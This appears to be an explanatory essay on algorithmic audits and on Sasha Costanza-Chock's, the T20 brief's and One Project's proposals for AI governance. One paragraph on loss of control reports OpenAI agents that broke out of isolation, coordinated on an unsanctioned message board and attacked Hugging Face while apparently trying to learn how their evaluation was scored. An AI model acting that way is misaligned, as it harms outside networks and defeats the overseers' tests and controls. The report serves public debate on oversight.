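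Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found just 13 different audit reports. They could not tell how many other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law won't apply to all of it.

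The published audits are hard to interpret. Many lack demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that accounting for these applicants could often bring the tools' impact ratios below 0.8. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the impact ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

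In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. City officials had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the reviewers made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. This may help explain why the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection once testified that it had received few complaints about the law.

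The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff, and a division for research and data analysis. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. Stricter enforcement could produce more and better audits, but the city would have to change its rules to set a pass mark or require audits to cover age and disability.

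### Europe and the AI companies

The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act were proposals when the League's team wrote their paper and have since become law. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for independent audits. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them against its rules, and most can do this themselves. In the League's terms, the two laws mainly require second-party and first-party audits, respectively.

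Who pays the auditors matters. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) drew on cases from other industries in which auditors had compromised their work because the company they were auditing selected, paid or employed them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicted that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital would shape the new market. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argued that the EU also needs audits by researchers and civil society groups, who are much closer to the League's idea of a third party.

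The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access for testing. METR tests their models by agreement with them, so it is not a third party in the paper's sense. To meet the paper's recommendation on disclosure, the companies would also have to let METR publish its key findings.

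## How does Costanza-Chock think AI should be governed?

An audit can show that a company's software treats people unfairly, but the company still owns the software and decides what to build next. Since 2023 Costanza-Chock has argued that ownership should change too. In a tweet that March, quoted in *AI Commons* (Varon, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2024), they pointed out that companies train generative AI on centuries of people's creative and intellectual work. They concluded that these systems should belong "to the commons, to all humanity", rather than to a handful of corporations.

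A commons in this sense still has rules about who may use it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities ran for themselves, some for centuries. Those that lasted tended to have clear membership, require members to contribute as well as take, and let the people affected change the rules. An AI commons like this might share its data only among its members, a narrower group than "all humanity". This is closer to what Costanza-Chock and their co-authors later proposed.

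### The search for an AI commons

One Project, Costanza-Chock's employer, commissioned the *AI Commons* report to find out who might build an AI commons. Coding Rights, a feminist organisation in Rio de Janeiro, carried out the field scan between July and December 2023, and the Ford Foundation also supported it. Costanza-Chock wrote the report with Joana Varon, Mariana Tamari, Berhan Taye and Vanessa Koetz.

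The team started with networks they already knew and went through existing lists, including the Algorithmic Justice League's list of auditors. They read what each organisation published about itself and kept those whose politics fitted, such as feminist, antiracist, decolonial or post-capitalist groups. They also asked ChatGPT for suggestions, but many of the organisations it named did not exist. Prompts with the word "commons" mainly produced Big Tech companies and their projects.

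The report counts 234 entities in Africa, Europe and the Americas. Fifteen are Big Tech companies, which the team included because of their power over the field, leaving at most 219 possible allies. The policy brief that Costanza-Chock later co-wrote gives the total as 247. It also cites the study under a title other than the published one, "AI Commons: Is there a field to nourish?", so the higher number probably comes from an earlier draft. One Project's *AI Commons*, the web page that presents the study, gives 234, as the report does.

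Varon and colleagues found many more critics of AI than builders of alternatives. Of the 234 entities, 118 were civil society organisations and 57 were academic, while only ten were cooperatives and nine were social movements. Most of those developing language models were private companies. North America had 47% of the total, and still had about 44% without the Big Tech companies.

The team sorted the most likely allies by what they could contribute. Those developing "decolonial" ideas and practices were mostly collectives from what the report calls the global majority, roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and Indigenous peoples elsewhere. Those working on governance were mostly in the US, as were most of the 14 auditing organisations on the team's list. Developers were more evenly spread. In Latin America they were single organisations or small collectives, while the north had large networks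 such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Some of these groups already do part of what a commons would require. In a data cooperative, the members decide together who may use their data and for what. The report lists seven examples, including two for health data and one for ride-hailing drivers, though two of the seven had already dissolved. The Māori Data Sovereignty Network and First Nations in Canada claim similar control for whole peoples. In Kenya, more than 150 people who did outsourced work on AI tools used by Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in May 2023. The team found only one project for people with disabilities, which belonged to Microsoft.

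The team did no interviews, relied on organisations' descriptions of themselves, and left out Asia-Pacific and the Middle East because it lacked the expertise. It also chose groups partly for their politics, so the count shows that sympathetic groups exist, but not that they could run AI systems together or would want to. One Project had an interest in a hopeful answer because it makes grants to such groups.

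### The brief to the G20

Varon and Costanza-Chock then turned the findings into a policy brief with Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. *Fostering a Federated AI Commons ecosystem* addressed the T20, a group of think tanks that gives the G20 governments non-binding advice. T20 Brasil, the group's organisation during Brazil's G20 presidency in 2024, put the brief online.

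The brief mainly calls for small models that communities and developers build together for particular tasks, instead of one large model for everything. It argues that large companies neglect people who matter little to their business. *Design Justice* earlier made the same argument about products in general.

Their evidence is a comparison of translation systems, *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (2023), by Asmelash Teka Hadgu, Paul Azunre and Gebru. Meta had announced a single model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. Hadgu and colleagues found problems with its translations in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and reported that models from two small organisations, Lesan and Ghana NLP, did better. Investors nevertheless assumed that Meta had made such organisations obsolete and became less willing to fund them. Hadgu co-founded Lesan and Azunre co-founded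 Ghana NLP, so both had a stake in the result, but they also know the languages far better than most people who test translation software.

Meta's model did better in a later test. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), Alabi and colleagues had systems translate health and technology news between English and five African languages, including Amharic. Meta's model had the best average score among the specialised translation models. They compared it with other multilingual models but not with Lesan's, so the 2023 result may still hold for Amharic. But that result covers only a few languages, and general-purpose models have improved enormously since, so it can't support a general claim that small local models work better.

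The case for small models now depends more on who controls them and what they cost to run. A community could train one on data it had agreed to share, using less energy and fewer chips. Gebru also thinks scarcity is good for research. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that researchers cannot innovate by pretending to have all the data, money and chips in the world. Small models would ease the shortage of computing power, one of the obstacles Garrido-Merchán lists for AI commons, but not free-riding, in which people use a shared resource without helping to maintain it. Large companies can free-ride too, which is why the brief would stop them from taking community-made datasets without consent or payment.

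#### Cooperatives and public equity

To pay for all this, T20 Brasil's brief recommends that governments favour data cooperatives, platform cooperatives (online services that their workers or users own) and small local firms when they buy AI. The brief also supports cooperatives for people who label data and moderate content, citing workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour training filters for toxic text and images, and who were often traumatised by the material. Members of a cooperative could set their own pay and conditions, but they would compete for contracts with firms that pay less. The AI Commons report had already warned that companies might respond to unions by moving the work to countries with weaker protection. Companies could respond to cooperatives in the same way, so the cooperatives would probably need the government contracts.

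The brief also calls for the public to own shares, preferably a controlling stake, in every company "built with public funding". The AI Commons report justifies this with an argument from the researcher Kate Crawford that taxpayers have supported AI through defence budgets, research agencies and tax breaks, while a few private owners have taken the profits. The brief does not say how much public funding a company must have received, so the rule could cover almost any technology firm that ever had a tax break or, on a narrow reading, might miss the largest ones. At a minimum, the brief says, the findings of publicly funded research should be free to read and reuse.

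#### Proof before release

People who think an AI product has harmed them usually have to prove it, often against a company with far more money. Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru would instead require large companies to show that a product is not harmful before deploying it. OpenAI, for example, would have to prove through third-party auditors that it had not trained its models on data taken without credit, consent or compensation. The brief cites Costanza-Chock's 2022 audit study on this point. A legal requirement could give such auditors the access that many of them lacked. But they would have no contract with the company, so someone else would have to pay them, and the brief does not say who.

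This demand is easier to apply to data than to harm in general. An auditor could compare a company's training data with its records of consent, but could not show that a general-purpose model will never hurt anyone. Regulators weigh a medicine's harms against its benefits rather than expecting proof that it will never hurt anyone, and a workable version of the brief's rule would have to do something similar.

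The authors distrust that kind of weighing. They argue that risk assessment has failed to protect natural resources in environmental law, and that the EU's rules on AI repeat the mistake by allowing high-risk AI to be used for national security, by police and against migrants. They also want fines proportional to a company's revenue, because companies now treat penalties as a running cost. The EU's AI Act does set fines this way, at up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst violations.

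#### Bans

The brief calls for some uses of AI to be banned or defunded rather than assessed. It proposes ending public funding for military AI, citing the Gospel, a system that Israel's army has used to select bombing targets in Gaza. It also proposes banning police use of biometric systems such as face recognition, including on migrants and refugees. These proposals follow from the view in *Design Justice* that designers should sometimes refuse to build a system. They are also the ones governments are least likely to adopt. The G20 includes the US, China and Russia, and the brief does not discuss what a country should do if its rivals keep funding military AI.

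### Existential risk

The T20 Brasil brief argues that Big Tech companies evade accountability for the harms they cause by promoting a narrative that AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and that the West must develop it before China. It describes this as speculation about "an AI apocalypse in the far future" that distracts people from harms the same companies are causing now. Its examples of present harm include a false face-recognition match that led to the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant.

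Their claims are about why companies talk about the risk of catastrophe and what effect that talk has. They do not argue that a catastrophe is impossible or estimate how likely it is, and a company could exploit a danger that was real. The brief cites only an open letter from May 2023 for the claim about motive. The AI Commons report adds that industry leaders' public warnings led to a series of meetings with politicians. Its authors took this as a sign of coordinated lobbying for rules that would leave the companies' monopolies alone.

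Many people who give the warning do not work for these companies. The best-known statement, a single sentence, was published in May 2023 by a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but so did Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. The left is also divided. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept on 14 September 2026, made much the same case as the brief. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published the same day in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The brief's account of motive may fit some executives, but it does not explain why people outside the companies are worried.

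Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that such warnings distract the public from immediate harms, at least after a brief exposure.

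Loss of control over AI is also a present concern. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack was far from causing extinction, but it harmed one of the networks that the AI Commons report had named as a possible ally. It also exposes a gap in the brief's remedy. The attack happened during a test, and a company that had to prove its product harmless only before deployment could still have run that test.

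The best defence of the brief is that the distraction happens in politics, which a survey of the public cannot measure. Gebru made this argument in autumn 2026. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused technology executives of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. On 29 September, after weeks of warning that their products might destroy humanity, executives had signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial site, reported this in the introduction to an interview with Gebru, under a headline urging that companies not be allowed to use runaway models as an excuse. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face was primarily OpenAI's failure.

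The White House agreement supports the brief better than the evidence available in 2024. It shows that executives can talk about extinction and still avoid binding rules, but not that the talk helped them do so, since the administration may not have wanted such rules anyway. People who fear a catastrophe, including Futrelle, often want binding rules too, and independent audits before release would serve both sides.

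### One Project's agenda

The two 2024 documents appear to be Costanza-Chock's fullest published statements on how to govern AI. Costanza-Chock has continued to speak about the subject. *Design justice scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock to speak at Center for Black Studies* (Frances, 2025) announced a talk at the University of California, Santa Barbara, titled "Technology, Artificial Intelligence and Design Justice for All", but described it mainly by reference to the 2020 book. Costanza-Chock's biography for Socialism 2026 lists shared power and ecological survival among the aims of their work and does not mention AI.

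Their employer, One Project, has since set out a larger programme in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which dates from early 2026, judging by the events it mentions. It ends with a biography of Justin Rosenstein, who co-founded One Project and the software company Asana. Costanza-Chock's name does not appear on it, although it recommends the AI Commons report as further reading. It therefore reflects the views of One Project and Rosenstein, and Costanza-Chock may not share all of them.

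The agenda would give the public power over AI in four areas:

- **Rules:** citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery and briefed by experts, would decide which risks are unacceptable.
- **Incentives:** governments would commission AI for public goals, and companies that train on humanity's collective knowledge would have to devote resources to those goals.
- **Wealth:** a public dividend would collect part of the gains from AI, and residents would decide together how to spend it.
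- **Ownership:** the public would hold shares with real voting power in AI companies above a certain size.

One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Citizens' assemblies would set the goals and limits, and a technical body would turn them into standards. National governments would do most of the enforcing, partly by controlling the supply of advanced chips. One Project thinks this could work without China, because a few democratic states already control that supply.

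One Project is more sympathetic to AI safety than the brief is. It says that technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the right objectives, "matters", but that even perfect alignment would not settle whose objectives those should be. It argues that AI currently serves whoever pays. GAIA would need both problems solved, since an assembly's decisions would be useless if the systems did not follow them.

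In the 2024 AI Commons report, Costanza-Chock and their co-authors complained that industry leaders were almost equating AI with nuclear weapons and so encouraging an arms race. One Project's agenda also makes the nuclear comparison, but uses arms control as an argument for ending the race. The brief would support small organisations and break up the monopolies, while One Project would make the public a part-owner of the biggest firms, which might give the public a reason to keep them big.

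One Project's evidence is weakest on whether governments would obey an assembly. It wrongly describes the recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate as binding, when the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assemblies, another of its examples, advised a parliament that then chose to hold referendums. One Project also cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", but helping to set rules is a smaller role than deciding them. It admits that OpenAI's 2023 experiments with public input never became binding. It thinks the most likely route to public ownership is a crisis in which AI companies need a bailout.
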